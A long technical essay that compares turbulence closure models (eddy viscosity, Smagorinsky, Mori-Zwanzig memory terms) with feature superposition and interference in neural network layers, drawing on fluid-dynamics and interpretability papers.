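$$\frac{\partial \tau_{ij}}{\partial t} + U_k\frac{\partial \tau_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = -\tau_{ik}\frac{\partial U_j}{\partial x_k} - \tau_{jk}\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_k} - \frac{\partial \langle u_i'u_j'u_k'\rangle}{\partial x_k} + \text{pressure and viscous terms}.$$

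The first two terms on the right contain only the mean flow and the stress. The third contains averages of products of three fluctuations, called third moments, which have ten independent components. The equation for the third moments contains fourth moments, and so on without end, as in the earlier example, where the rate of change of $z$ depended on $z^2$ and that of $z^2$ on $z^3$. The modeller therefore has to stop at some level and guess the next moments.

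### Eddy viscosity

The usual guess applies at the first level. In 1877 Joseph Boussinesq suggested that eddies mix momentum roughly as molecules do, only much more strongly. The stress is then proportional to the strain rate of the mean flow, which measures how fast the flow stretches and shears the fluid:

$$\tau_{ij} = \tfrac{2}{3}K\delta_{ij} - 2\nu_t S_{ij}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac12\left(\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_j} + \frac{\partial U_j}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

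Here $K = \tfrac12\langle u_i'u_i'\rangle$ is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per unit mass, $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\nu_t$ is the eddy viscosity. The term with $K$ acts like an extra pressure, so the model replaces the six unknown stresses with one unknown, $\nu_t$.

A two-equation model calculates $\nu_t$ from two further variables. The most familiar choice uses $K$ and the rate $\epsilon$ at which viscosity turns that energy into heat. The only combination of these with the units of a viscosity is $K^2/\epsilon$, and the standard K-epsilon model sets

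$$\nu_t = 0.09\,\frac{K^2}{\epsilon}, \qquad \frac{DK}{Dt} = \Pi - \epsilon + \dots, \qquad \frac{D\epsilon}{Dt} = \frac{\epsilon}{K}\left(1.44\,\Pi - 1.92\,\epsilon\right) + \dots$$

$D/Dt$ is the rate of change following the mean flow, and the dots stand for terms that spread $K$ and $\epsilon$ through the fluid. $\Pi = \nu_t S^2$, with $S = \sqrt{2S_{ij}S_{ij}}$, is the rate at which the mean flow transfers energy to the fluctuations. The equation for $K$ is an energy budget, and the equation for $\epsilon$ is largely patterned on it. Modellers fitted the constants to simple flows. The 1.92, for instance, sets how quickly turbulence decays when the mean flow supplies no energy. With $\Pi = 0$ and no spreading, $K$ falls in the model in proportion to $t^{-1/0.92}$, or about $t^{-1.09}$.

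The two extra variables give the model some memory, because $K$ reflects how much energy the mean flow supplied earlier. But the model's shear stress is still proportional to the current strain rate. If the straining suddenly stops, this stress disappears at once, whereas real eddies take roughly $K/\epsilon$ to lose the alignment the straining gave them.

### Filtering and the energy cascade

Large-eddy simulation averages over small regions of space instead of over repetitions. The large eddies stay in the calculation and only those smaller than a chosen width $\Delta$ drop out. The filtered velocity is a local weighted average,

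$$\bar u_i(x) = \int G_\Delta(x - r)\,u_i(r)\,dr.$$

In *Effective Drift Velocity from Turbulent Transport by Vorticity* (2022), the weighting function $G_\Delta$ must integrate to one, be symmetric, and have most of its weight within a region about as wide as $\Delta$. The simplest choice is a plain average over a box.

Filtering also leaves a term that the filtered velocity does not determine, the subgrid stress $\tau_{ij} = \overline{u_iu_j} - \bar u_i\bar u_j$. If the fluid in one half of a box moves at 1 and in the other half at 3, the filtered velocity is 2 and the subgrid stress is 1. Girimaji (2026), in *AI Meets Turbulence Modeling*, writes a single equation for both kinds of averaging, in which the subgrid stress becomes the Reynolds stress when the filter is an average over repetitions.

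Models of the subgrid stress rely on the energy cascade. Large eddies break up into successively smaller ones, passing energy down until viscosity turns it into heat. The smallest eddies, at the Kolmogorov scale, can be thousands of times smaller than the largest, so simulating all of them takes a lot of computation. *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks* (Freitas, de Wit and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of variables in a full simulation at about $Re^{9/4}$, where the Reynolds number $Re$ is the flow's speed times its size, divided by the viscosity. A tenfold increase in $Re$ multiplies the number of variables by almost 180.

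Between the largest and smallest sizes lies the inertial range, where energy arrives from above and leaves below at the same rate $\epsilon$. If only $\epsilon$ and the eddy's size $r$ matter there, the units fix how fast an eddy turns and how long it lasts:

$$\delta v(r) \sim (\epsilon r)^{1/3}, \qquad t(r) \sim \epsilon^{-1/3}r^{2/3}.$$

If $\Delta$ lies in the inertial range, the resolved eddies lose energy at the rate $\epsilon$ on average, whatever the details of the smaller eddies. This simplifies the modelling a good deal, because the model mainly has to remove energy at this rate.

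The Smagorinsky model, the best-known subgrid model, follows from the same reasoning in three lines. Suppose that the subgrid stress acts as an eddy viscosity $\nu_s$ which depends only on $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$. The units require $\nu_s \propto \epsilon^{1/3}\Delta^{4/3}$. The viscosity drains energy at the rate $\nu_s|\bar S|^2$, where $|\bar S|$ is the strain rate of the filtered flow, and this must equal $\epsilon$. Eliminating $\epsilon$ gives

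$$\nu_s = (C_s\Delta)^2\,|\bar S|.$$

Everything on the right comes from the resolved flow except the constant $C_s$, which modellers often set between 0.1 and 0.2. A "dynamic" version estimates the coefficient during the simulation by filtering the resolved flow a second time at a larger width and comparing the two levels.

### Where eddy viscosity fails

Energy moves from large eddies to small ones only on average. At some places and times, small eddies return energy to larger ones, which is called backscatter. The energy that the resolved flow loses to the subgrid stress is $-\tau_{ij}\bar S_{ij}$. In the Smagorinsky model this equals $\nu_s|\bar S|^2$, which can never be negative, so the model can't represent backscatter. The viscosity could be made negative where energy flows back, but a negative viscosity amplifies small disturbances and can make the simulation blow up. Missing backscatter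 is part of the reason that many traditional subgrid models damp the flow too much and some are numerically unstable, according to *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig—reduced models for multiscale systems* (Williams, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026).

A second problem appears before the cascade has formed. The Taylor-Green vortex, a standard test flow, starts as a smooth pattern of large eddies and later breaks up. At the start there are no small eddies, so the exact subgrid stress is zero. Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *Non-Markovian Closure Models for Large Eddy Simulations using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, found that the Smagorinsky model drained energy from this flow from the first moment, because its formula uses only the strain rate of the large eddies, which is already nonzero.

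Eddy viscosity also assumes that the stress at a point depends only on the strain there at that moment. In general, the stress depends on the earlier flow throughout a neighbourhood of the point. Girimaji, building on a 1970 paper by John Lumley, points out that turbulence in this respect resembles a viscoelastic material such as dough, whose resistance depends on its past stretching.

The last section showed that a memoryless model works when the hidden variables settle long before the resolved ones change much. Under the scaling laws above, turbulence has no such gap in timescales. An eddy half as large as another lasts about 0.63 times as long, and an eddy must be about 32 times smaller to last a tenth as long. The largest eddies that a filter removes therefore change almost as slowly as the smallest it keeps.

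It helps to compare a flow that does have a gap. Behind a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100, the flow sheds vortices in a regular rhythm. *Physics-Informed and Data-Driven Discovery of Governing Equations for Complex Phenomena* (2023) describes a model of it with three variables. Two of them, $x$ and $y$, follow the oscillation, and the third, $z$, measures how much the vortices distort the mean flow:

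$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\lambda\,(z - x^2 - y^2).$$

When $\lambda$ is large, $z$ quickly settles to $x^2 + y^2$. Substituting this value into the other two equations closes them without a memory term. But an algorithm that learned the equations only from settled trajectories returned a rule with cubic terms in $x$ and $y$, rather than the simpler three-variable law that produced the data. The cubic rule is an accurate closure for settled motion, but it doesn't describe what happens when $z$ starts away from $x^2 + y^2$.

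### From eddy viscosity to memory

Eddy viscosity is a limiting case of the Mori-Zwanzig memory term. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations in isotropic turbulence from Kraichnan's fully resolved DIA closure* (2026) derives this limit for the direct-interaction approximation, a theory by Robert Kraichnan that accounts for how long velocity fluctuations stay correlated. The very largest scales of motion stay correlated much longer than all the other motions that enter their memory term. Their memory integral therefore has the same form as ordinary viscous damping and adds a constant to the viscosity $\nu$. This separation of timescales doesn't hold for a filter placed in the middle of the inertial range.

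Parish and Duraisamy therefore tried to keep the memory term. They wrote the flow as a sum of waves, treated the long waves as resolved, and used a simple projection that sets all the short waves to zero. If the short waves start at zero, as in the Taylor-Green vortex, the noise term disappears. The short waves' later effects on the long waves then enter only through the memory term.

The exact memory term requires the orthogonal dynamics, so they replaced it with an extra variable $w$ for each resolved wave:

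$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{2}{\tau}\,w + 2\,m(u).$$

The term $m(u)$ is the first effect that the short waves have on the long ones. Pairs of long waves generate a short wave, which then acts back on the long waves. The t-model multiplies this same expression by the elapsed time. In this "finite memory" model, old contributions to $w$ decay, and if the flow changes slowly, $w$ settles at $\tau\,m(u)$. The method thus restores a small part of what the filter removed. The equation does not force $w$ to oppose the present motion, so $w$ can in principle also return energy.

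The derivation doesn't determine the memory length $\tau$. Parish and Duraisamy estimated it from 60 simulations of Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional relative of the Navier-Stokes equations whose solutions form shocks but are not chaotic. The best memory length was close to 0.2 divided by the fastest rate at which the resolved waves can change, and it was longer on coarser grids.

| Test flow | Full and reduced resolution | Smagorinsky model | Finite memory model |
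|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 2,048 and 32 waves | Fair total energy, but a wrong subgrid term | Close to the full simulation |
| Decaying isotropic turbulence | 512³ and 64³ | Good | About as good as the dynamic version |
| Taylor-Green vortex, $Re$ = 1,600 | 256³ and 32³ | Drains too much energy | Close to the full simulation |
| Flow in a channel | Published full simulation and 32 × 64 × 32 | Good (dynamic version) | Similar to the dynamic version |

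The memory model's clearest gain came in the Taylor-Green vortex, where the cascade builds up from nothing. The Smagorinsky model's assumptions hold best in isotropic turbulence, which has no preferred direction or location, and Parish and Duraisamy warned against concluding that the memory model did much better there. The t-model was too dissipative in the vortex flow, as one might expect from a formula whose memory weight keeps growing with time.

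A follow-up paper, *A Dynamic Subgrid Scale Model for Large Eddy Simulations* (Parish and Duraisamy, 2016), removed the need to choose $\tau$ by hand by comparing two filter widths, as the dynamic Smagorinsky model does. The derivation works only for a filter that cuts off sharply at some wavelength, because the filter must be a projection, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. A Gaussian filter isn't a projection because it weakens short waves without removing them, so a second application weakens them further.

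These closures keep the memory term and drop the noise term, which suits a flow that starts smooth but not one that is turbulent from the start. De Wit and colleagues note that modelling papers often overlook the link between the two terms. A model that fits the memory term freely and ignores the noise may therefore violate the fluctuation-dissipation relation without anyone noticing.

### How long is the memory of turbulence?

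The memory length can be measured instead of assumed. *Data-driven learning of Mori–Zwanzig operators for isotropic turbulence* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applied the regression method from the last section to full simulations of isotropic turbulence. The researchers computed the Markov term, the memory kernel and the noise, and confirmed that the memory and noise were related as the theory requires.

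*Mori-Zwanzig dimensionality reduction for turbulent flows* (Livescu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation on a grid of 128 points in each direction. It ran for 1,000 integral time scales (the lifetime of the largest eddies) and produced about 100,000 snapshots. The researchers filtered each snapshot and kept the result on a grid of 4 × 4 × 4 points. They could use Gaussian and box filters because the projection was the regression on the filtered velocities, not the filter itself.

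*Physics-Informed and Data-Driven Discovery of Governing Equations for Complex Phenomena* reports that the memory kernel fell to 1% of the Markov term's size within a tenth of an integral time scale. The kernel decayed more slowly as the filter became wider, but the filter's shape made little difference. The paper interprets the slower decay as a shift of influence from the Markov term to the memory.

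The direction of this result agrees with the cascade. Doubling the filter width removes eddies up to twice as large, and by the scaling law the largest of these last about 1.6 times as long. The memory is also fairly short, so modellers can cut the integral off early. The exact size of the shift is less reliable because the regression was linear. As the example $dx/dt = -x^3$ showed, a linear projection turns nonlinear effects of the resolved variables into apparent memory and noise, so some of the measured memory could come from the projection. *Regression-based projection for learning Mori-Zwanzig operators for isotropic turbulence*, from the same research group, states that linearity significantly limits the method's use for turbulence modelling, and the group went on to develop nonlinear versions.

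Tian and colleagues also found that the choice of resolved variables strongly affected prediction errors, and that adding past values reduced the errors further. Livescu and colleagues list candidate variables beyond the filtered velocities, including the gradients and products of those velocities and the subgrid stresses.

### Two tests from 2026

Williams and colleagues returned to Burgers' equation in November 2026. They described the solution with 67 coefficients, each multiplying a shape supplied by a neural network instead of the usual wave, and kept four of them in the reduced model. With the Markov term alone, the model's average error was 6.6%. Adding memory lowered it to 2.9%, although the advantage disappeared towards the end of the run. They calculated the kernels from one set of starting conditions and tested them on another outside it, so the errors show how well the model predicts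 new cases.

However, the memory model typically needed time steps 100 times smaller than those of either the memoryless model or the full model. It must also sum over the stored past at each step. For a full model with only 67 coefficients, this reduction may well save no computing.

The same study also tried a closure in which a generative model, of the type that produces images from noise, drew a random value for the missing term at each step, given the four present coefficients. Its average error was 2.4%, slightly better than the memory model's, and it used a twentieth as many time steps as the full simulation. This does not establish that memory is unnecessary, because the generative model was trained and run on only one starting condition. Along a single trajectory that never repeats, the present coefficients determine how far the run has progressed, and therefore its past. Testing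 many starting conditions would make the comparison fairer, but Williams and colleagues leave that to later work.

The graph-network model of Freitas and colleagues predicts the accelerations of thousands of small particles drifting in three-dimensional isotropic turbulence. The particles' positions and velocities are the resolved variables, and the surrounding fluid, which the model does not compute, is unresolved. For each particle, a neural network combines information from all neighbours within a fixed distance. One such network processes the current arrangement of particles, and up to five more process earlier arrangements.

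Real particles sometimes get caught in an intense small vortex and accelerate far more than usual. Without memory terms, the model strongly underestimated how often this happens. With three it came closer, and with five it agreed well with the full simulation, even for very rare accelerations. It also reproduced how pairs of particles drift apart and how groups of four change shape, though it had been trained only to predict accelerations over short periods. It slightly overestimated the number of pairs that separate very fast.

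This model extends the single-particle model by de Wit and colleagues, which needed the local velocity gradient as an additional input because one particle carries no information about its surroundings. Freitas and colleagues argue that a model using one particle alone would need an extremely long memory, while neighbouring particles supply much of the same information directly. As with the filter widths, a model that follows less of the flow needs more of the flow's past. But the training and the tests used the same kind of turbulence, so the results can't show whether the learned memory would work in another flow.

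### Does every flow need its own closure?

Girimaji argued in October 2026 that in many cases a memory kernel learned from some flows wouldn't work for others. In this account, the kernel depends on the shape of the boundaries, the Reynolds number and whatever drives the flow. Different flows have different large-scale instabilities, and therefore different kernels. A kernel learned from a finite set of flows may work for flows that fall between those examples, but it isn't guaranteed to work for an instability missing from the training data.

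Researchers often pool data from many flows in the hope of finding a universal closure. Suppose the same local strain occurs in two flows, with a stress of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. A model that receives only the local strain and minimises the squared error will predict 2 if both flows are equally common in the data, which is wrong for both. If the first flow supplies three quarters of the data, the prediction moves to 1.5, which is still wrong for both. Adding a third flow with a different stress only adds another value to the average. A larger network doesn't help either, because the input lacks the information that separates the cases.

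Girimaji doesn't claim that this happens everywhere. The proposed test is the ratio $SK/\epsilon$, which compares how long the effects of the turbulence's past last, $K/\epsilon$, with how long the mean flow takes to deform the turbulence, $1/S$. When the ratio is far below one, those effects fade before the mean flow can organise the fluctuations. The stress then depends on local conditions, so a closure learned with one boundary shape should work with another. When the ratio is far above one, long-lived structures remain among the fluctuations, and the closure has to include their history.

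The boundary between the two cases is unclear, and Girimaji leaves its numerical value to future work. In the simple flow near a wall that modellers used to set the K-epsilon model's constant of 0.09, the mean flow supplies energy at a rate $\Pi$ equal to the rate $\epsilon$ at which viscosity removes it. Setting $\Pi = \epsilon$ gives $0.09\,(SK/\epsilon)^2 = 1$, so $SK/\epsilon$ is about 3.3. Eddy viscosity gives useful results in this flow even though the ratio is above one, so the ratio may rank flows by difficulty without marking a sharp limit.

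The mathematics of the last section supports part of the argument. Mori's projection depends on the distribution of states, which is why the memory weights in the two-variable example changed with the assumed starting values. Two flows can obey the same Navier-Stokes equations but have different distributions of states, so a regression will generally find different kernels and Markov terms for them.

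The pooling argument applies only to models whose inputs are local. In Girimaji's own general formula, the stress depends on the history of the resolved flow throughout a neighbourhood. A model that receives enough of this history, or a description of the boundaries, could distinguish the two flows and avoid the averaging. It would still need training data that cover the relevant instabilities.

Parish and Duraisamy derived the form of the memory in their closures from the equations of motion instead of from data, and only its length, $\tau$, had to fit the flow. The same form worked in isotropic turbulence, the Taylor-Green vortex and channel flow. These flows are fairly simple, and even there accuracy depended on a suitable $\tau$, but the results show that a closure can carry over from one flow to another without a universal kernel.

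For flows with a high Reynolds number and long-lived structures, Girimaji recommends computing those structures explicitly and using a local model only for the disordered motion around them. In Mori-Zwanzig terms, this moves the slowest unresolved variables into the resolved set, so that the memory from the remaining ones decays quickly enough for an eddy viscosity to work.

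## What exactly is unresolved when features interfere?

In a fluid simulation, every motion smaller than the filter width is unresolved. A network has no equivalent of the filter width, so what is unresolved depends on which variables we choose to resolve. With the same weights and overlapping directions, one choice leaves nothing out and another leaves out much of the layer.

### Signal, cross-talk and residual

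Suppose that a layer has $m$ dimensions and represents $d$ features. Its activation vector is

$$h = Wf + \xi = \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j\,w_j + \xi,$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, the column $w_j$ of the matrix $W$ is its direction, and the residual $\xi$ is whatever the features do not account for. A linear readout of feature $i$ is the dot product of $h$ with some direction $v_i$. Shi and colleagues split it into three parts:

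$$v_i\cdot h = \underbrace{(v_i\cdot w_i)\,f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(v_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{v_i\cdot\xi}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The simplest readout uses the feature's own direction, $v_i = w_i$. If the directions have unit length, the signal is exactly $f_i$, and each other feature is added with a weight equal to its overlap with feature $i$.

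When $d$ exceeds $m$, these overlaps can't all be zero. For unit directions,

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The proof uses the matrix $W^TW$, which contains all the dot products between directions. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in a space of $m$ dimensions. The squares of $m$ numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, so subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal leaves the bound.

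In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the average squared overlap between two features is therefore at least 0.0009, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.03. Suppose 20 other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps are as often positive as negative. The typical cross-talk is then about $\sqrt{20\times 0.0009} \approx 0.13$, which is small compared with a signal of 1. If all the features were active at once, the cross-talk would be about 3.

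The bound concerns the directions, but the error also depends on the readout. For uncorrelated, zero-mean features of equal variance and no residual, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout can reduce the squared error by a factor of $d/m$ when the directions attain the bound, which is a factor of ten in the example. But the best readout direction is $w_i$ multiplied by $m/d$, so it shrinks both the signal and the cross-talk to a tenth of their strength.

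### A wrong reading and a lost one

The first section's three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, attain the bound exactly. Each of the six ordered pairs has a squared overlap of ¼, so the sum is 1.5, which equals $3(3-2)/2$. The readout of A is $f_A - \tfrac12(f_B + f_C)$. This formula explains the earlier table. When one feature is active, the ReLU makes the readout exact. Two equally active features each appear at half strength, and three equally active features cancel to zero.

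Unequal strengths can cause a larger error. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.4, the three readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The ReLU sets both negative readouts to zero, so only A remains, even though B is also active.

A better decoder can correct some of these errors. Because the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves $h$ unchanged, so the vector determines the differences between the strengths but not their common level. If we know that no strength is negative and that at least one feature is inactive, the smallest strength must be zero, which determines the common level. The decoder then recovers A and B at full strength from the same vector for which the ReLU readout gives half their strength, and it also detects B at 0.4.

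When all three features are equally active and cancel, no decoder can recover them, and no later layer that depends only on this vector can respond to them. Losing this information therefore doesn't make those layers harder to predict. The half-strength readings, however, can cause prediction errors, because they distort information that is available to the next layer.

### Four choices of resolved variables

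Suppose first that the researcher tracks the exact strength of every feature and that the residual is zero. Then nothing is unresolved, because $f$ determines $h$ and $h$ determines the next layer. If a fixed decoder turns the next layer's vector into feature strengths, those strengths are predictable too. The memory and noise terms are then both zero if the Mori-Zwanzig projection is a conditional expectation.

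A sparse account of the rule may fail here. A neuron with input weights $u$ receives $\sum_j (u\cdot w_j)f_j$, and when the directions $w_j$ overlap, almost all $d$ of the weights $u\cdot w_j$ are nonzero. Writing out the connections between two layers of 30 million features each would take 900 trillion numbers. A readable account has to drop most of them, and if the dropped ones matter, it predicts the wrong next state even though its variables were sufficient.

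The second choice is to follow only some of the features. The activation is then $h = W_Rf_R + W_Uf_U + \xi$, where $R$ marks the followed features and $U$ the omitted ones. Two inputs with the same $f_R$ can have different $f_U$ and so produce different activations at the next layer. The omitted features are unresolved variables in the full Mori-Zwanzig sense.

The projection must then replace them with some value. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Wang, Benner and Heiland, 2026) uses zero and, for linear systems, obtains the same three terms as in the earlier two-variable example.

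Setting omitted sparse features to zero gives each one its correct value on most inputs, but it puts their average effect into the noise term, whereas a conditional expectation puts it into the Markov term. This average may be far from zero when many features are omitted. For example, if 10,000 omitted features are each active on 1% of inputs, about 100 are active at a time.

An omitted feature matters only if the layer represents it. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), training leaves some features with directions of length zero when the layer is too narrow. These features contribute nothing to $h$, so omitting them from a description loses no information about what the network does next. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* similarly distinguishes an implicit cutoff, the finest structure that the trained network resolves, from an explicit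 cutoff set by the researcher's tool. Here, the unresolved features are only those that the network represents but the tool's cutoff excludes.

The third choice comes from "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.), which suggests that a network in superposition noisily simulates a larger, sparser network. The larger network would represent the same features without interference. If its features are the resolved variables, the difference between its predictions and the real network's behaviour is a model error.

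Levine and Stuart (2021), in *A Framework for Machine Learning of Model Error in Dynamical Systems*, give a definition that makes this precise. They write the true next state as

$$x_{k+1} = \Psi_0(x_k) + m(x_k),$$

where $\Psi_0$ is the imperfect known rule and $m$ is the correction. When the system also has hidden variables, the correction depends on the past values of $x$ and on the hidden starting state.

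The three-feature layer shows the simpler case. Suppose its output is repeatedly fed back in as its input, and the larger network would pass every strength on unchanged. If A and B start at 1, the larger network would keep them there, while the actual layer gives ½, then ¼, then ⅛. The correction is always minus half the current strengths. Earlier strengths would not improve the prediction, because the current strengths were sufficient and only the rule for updating them was wrong.

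In turbulence, the system with more variables is real and the smaller description approximates it, whereas here the smaller network is real and the larger one is an idealisation. Olah and colleagues stress that the interference weights are real connections in the smaller network. In their simplest toy model, the ideal weights are known because the network should only copy its input. For a trained network, one would have to find them, perhaps by building the larger network and training it further. But the extra training might change the features or add connections that the original network was never approximating. The model error therefore depends on an idealisation that may have no unique definition.

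The use of the term "model error" varies between fields. *Model Error in Data Assimilation* (2013) counts unresolved scales as a source of model error, while *Efficient Closure Learning in Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists unresolved physics and model-form error as separate things that a closure may represent. The distinction matters in practice because a better rule can correct an error that depends only on the present resolved variables, whereas correcting an error due to hidden variables calls for past values or more variables.

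The fourth choice is the one available for trained networks. A dictionary assigns strengths $z$, called latents, to its learned directions $D$, and

$$h = Dz + e,$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error. The latents and the error together determine $h$, but the latents alone usually don't, so $e$ is unresolved. It can contain features that the dictionary lacks, and it can also contain mistakes in the strengths of features that it has.

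Suppose a dictionary for the three-feature layer contains only A and B, and chooses the nonnegative strengths that best reconstruct $h$. If A and C are both active at strength 1, the best fit is A at ½ and B at 0, which leaves three quarters of the squared length of $h$ in the error. If A alone is active at ½, the latents are the same but the error is zero. The next layer can respond differently to these two inputs even though their latents are identical. Tracking the true strengths of A and B would be better, because omitting C would still leave A's strength correct.

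Some of the error may be predictable from the latents. For example, if a dictionary always underestimates strengths by a tenth, we can calculate the error and add it to the Markov term. Only the unpredictable part becomes orthogonal noise.

| Resolved variables | What is missing | Could earlier layers' values help? | Status in the physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact strength of every feature, with no residual | Nothing | No | Closed description |
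| The exact strengths of some features | The other features and any residual | Yes, if they carry information about what is missing | Unresolved variables |
| The features of an imagined network without interference | A correction to the rule | No, if the actual strengths are known and complete | Model error |
| Dictionary latents | The reconstruction error | Yes, if they carry information about the error | Unresolved variables |

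Closure is easy to obtain if the features don't have to mean anything. For example, a dictionary with two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, reconstructs every vector perfectly. Its description is closed, but a reader learns nothing new from it. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that accurate reconstruction does not identify the directions a network uses. A small reconstruction error is evidence that little is unresolved, but only weak evidence that the latents are the right features.

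### More variables than dimensions

Turbulence models reduce the number of variables, but a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so a complete list of features has more variables than the state it describes. This is a serious objection to treating a feature-level description as a coarse-graining.

The Mori-Zwanzig formalism allows long lists of resolved variables. Its general equation works with any functions of the state, although *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) divides the state's degrees of freedom into resolved and unresolved ones. But a long enough list may leave nothing unresolved. If the researcher follows all $d$ linear readouts $w_i\cdot h$, and the directions span the space, the readouts determine $h$. They are also redundant, so their correlation matrix, which has rank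 at most $m$, has no inverse. Mori's formula then needs a modified inverse that ignores the redundant combinations.

Sparsity partly answers the objection, because any one input has a short description. If 100 of 30 million features are active, the description consists of 100 strengths and about 2,000 bits to identify the active features. That can be much less than the thousands of numbers in a large model's residual stream.

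But the 100 active features change from one input to the next, whereas the fluid modeller keeps the same few variables at all times. A general feature-level theory of the network therefore needs rules for all 30 million features.

Sparsity also makes it easier to recover $f$ from $h$. If the directions are suitable and at most $k$ features are active, the number of dimensions needed for exact recovery grows only in proportion to $k\log(d/k)$, according to Shi and colleagues, but recovery requires solving an optimisation problem for each input. For a single linear readout to work on all such inputs, the number of dimensions must grow nearly as $k^2$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a ReLU readout with a suitable bias can identify exactly which features are active, though not necessarily their strengths.

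When recovery is exact and the residual is zero, $f$ and $h$ contain the same information. Converting one to the other removes no variables, so there is no closure problem. Sparsity makes the feature description of each input compact, but does not make it a coarse-graining. The network may still suffer from cross-talk, because its next layer applies dot products and simple nonlinear functions to $h$ without first solving an optimisation problem to recover $f$. An observer who knows $f$ can predict the resulting errors.

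A real reduction happens when the researcher omits features or uses a coarser dictionary. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes how a "scientist" feature can split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. Returning to the smaller dictionary merges these cases, much as a wider filter merges small eddies. The LessWrong forum post *renormalization roadmap* also considers treating a sparse autoencoder as a coarse-graining, and notes that there are likely many ways to coarse-grain a representation and no way to invert the step.

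The closest match to filtering a flow is therefore to compare two dictionaries of different sizes and treat the larger one as the full system. Unlike a fluid's grid, the larger dictionary may be incomplete, and its additional latents may not correspond to smaller or faster parts of the computation.

### The closest counterpart of the Reynolds stress

Averaging the products of velocities in the flow equations leaves the Reynolds stress, and averaging a network's nonlinear functions leaves a similar term. Let $X$ be the cross-talk that reaches a neuron from features the description omits, and suppose that it follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. A linear neuron would pass on an average of zero. A ReLU removes the negative half and keeps the positive half, so

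$$E[\mathrm{ReLU}(X)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{x}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,dx = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,s.$$

A model that replaced the cross-talk with its average would predict zero. Like the Reynolds stress, the missing term depends on the size of the fluctuations, which their average does not determine.

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, derives the same average and contrasts it with a linear system, in which positive and negative interference cancel. Zhou studies steering, in which researchers add feature directions to a network's activations to change its behaviour, and argues that the one-sided contributions from interference build up as researchers combine more features. Zhou does not mention turbulence, so the comparison with the Reynolds stress is an inference.

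In the layer with 10,000 features, 20 of them active, the typical cross-talk was about 0.13. If a ReLU at zero follows each readout, an inactive feature appears at an average strength of about 0.05. The nearly 10,000 inactive features then add up to about 530, compared with 20 from the active ones, which is a strong reason for thresholds above zero.

The effect is largest for neurons near their threshold. If the resolved features give a neuron an average input $\mu$, Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, give the mean output as

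$$E[\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu + X)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right) + s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The excess over $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu)$ is 0.4$s$ at $\mu = 0$, 0.08$s$ when $\mu$ is one standard deviation above or below zero, and under 0.01$s$ at two. A neuron far from its threshold behaves almost linearly, and its cross-talk nearly averages out.

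With Zwanzig's projection, this average becomes part of the Markov term. The rest of the cross-talk's effect is noise, at least in this first step, and it is larger than the correction, with a standard deviation of about 0.58$s$ at $\mu = 0$. Adding 0.4$s$ to a model makes its predictions right on average over many inputs, but leaves a sizeable error on each one. If the description includes every feature, $X$ is known for each input and there is no average to take.

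A closure also needs a value for $s$. If $s$ is the same for all inputs, a constant correction to each neuron's output is enough at a fixed $\mu$. But cross-talk grows with the number of active features, and doubling that number from 20 to 40 raises $s$ by about 40%. The closure could include the total activity of the omitted features as another variable, as the k-epsilon model does with the energy of the turbulent fluctuations. It would then also need a rule for how that activity changes from layer to layer.

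The factor of 0.4 depends on the assumption that interference follows a bell curve. Wright and colleagues loosely justify this with the central limit theorem, since the sum of many small independent contributions approaches a bell curve. A few active features may not produce one. In the three-feature layer, cross-talk from nonnegative features is never positive, so a ReLU at zero removes all of it from an inactive feature and the average is zero. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that much of the interference aligns with the signal. The mean interference is then not zero, and treating it as noise would discard useful information.

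## When does interference act like noise, and when does it carry memory?

Cross-talk comes from particular features along particular directions, so it is deterministic for a given network and input. It acts like noise when an observer can't predict it from the present or past resolved features. Theorists can calculate when this happens in a few simple models.

### How errors add up over layers

Two random unit directions in $m$ dimensions have an average dot product of zero and an average squared dot product of $1/m$. In the layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the average squared dot product is 0.001, close to the lower bound of 0.0009 for any arrangement. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, the cross-talk in one readout is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$. For $k = 50$ and $m = 4{,}096$, this is 0.11.

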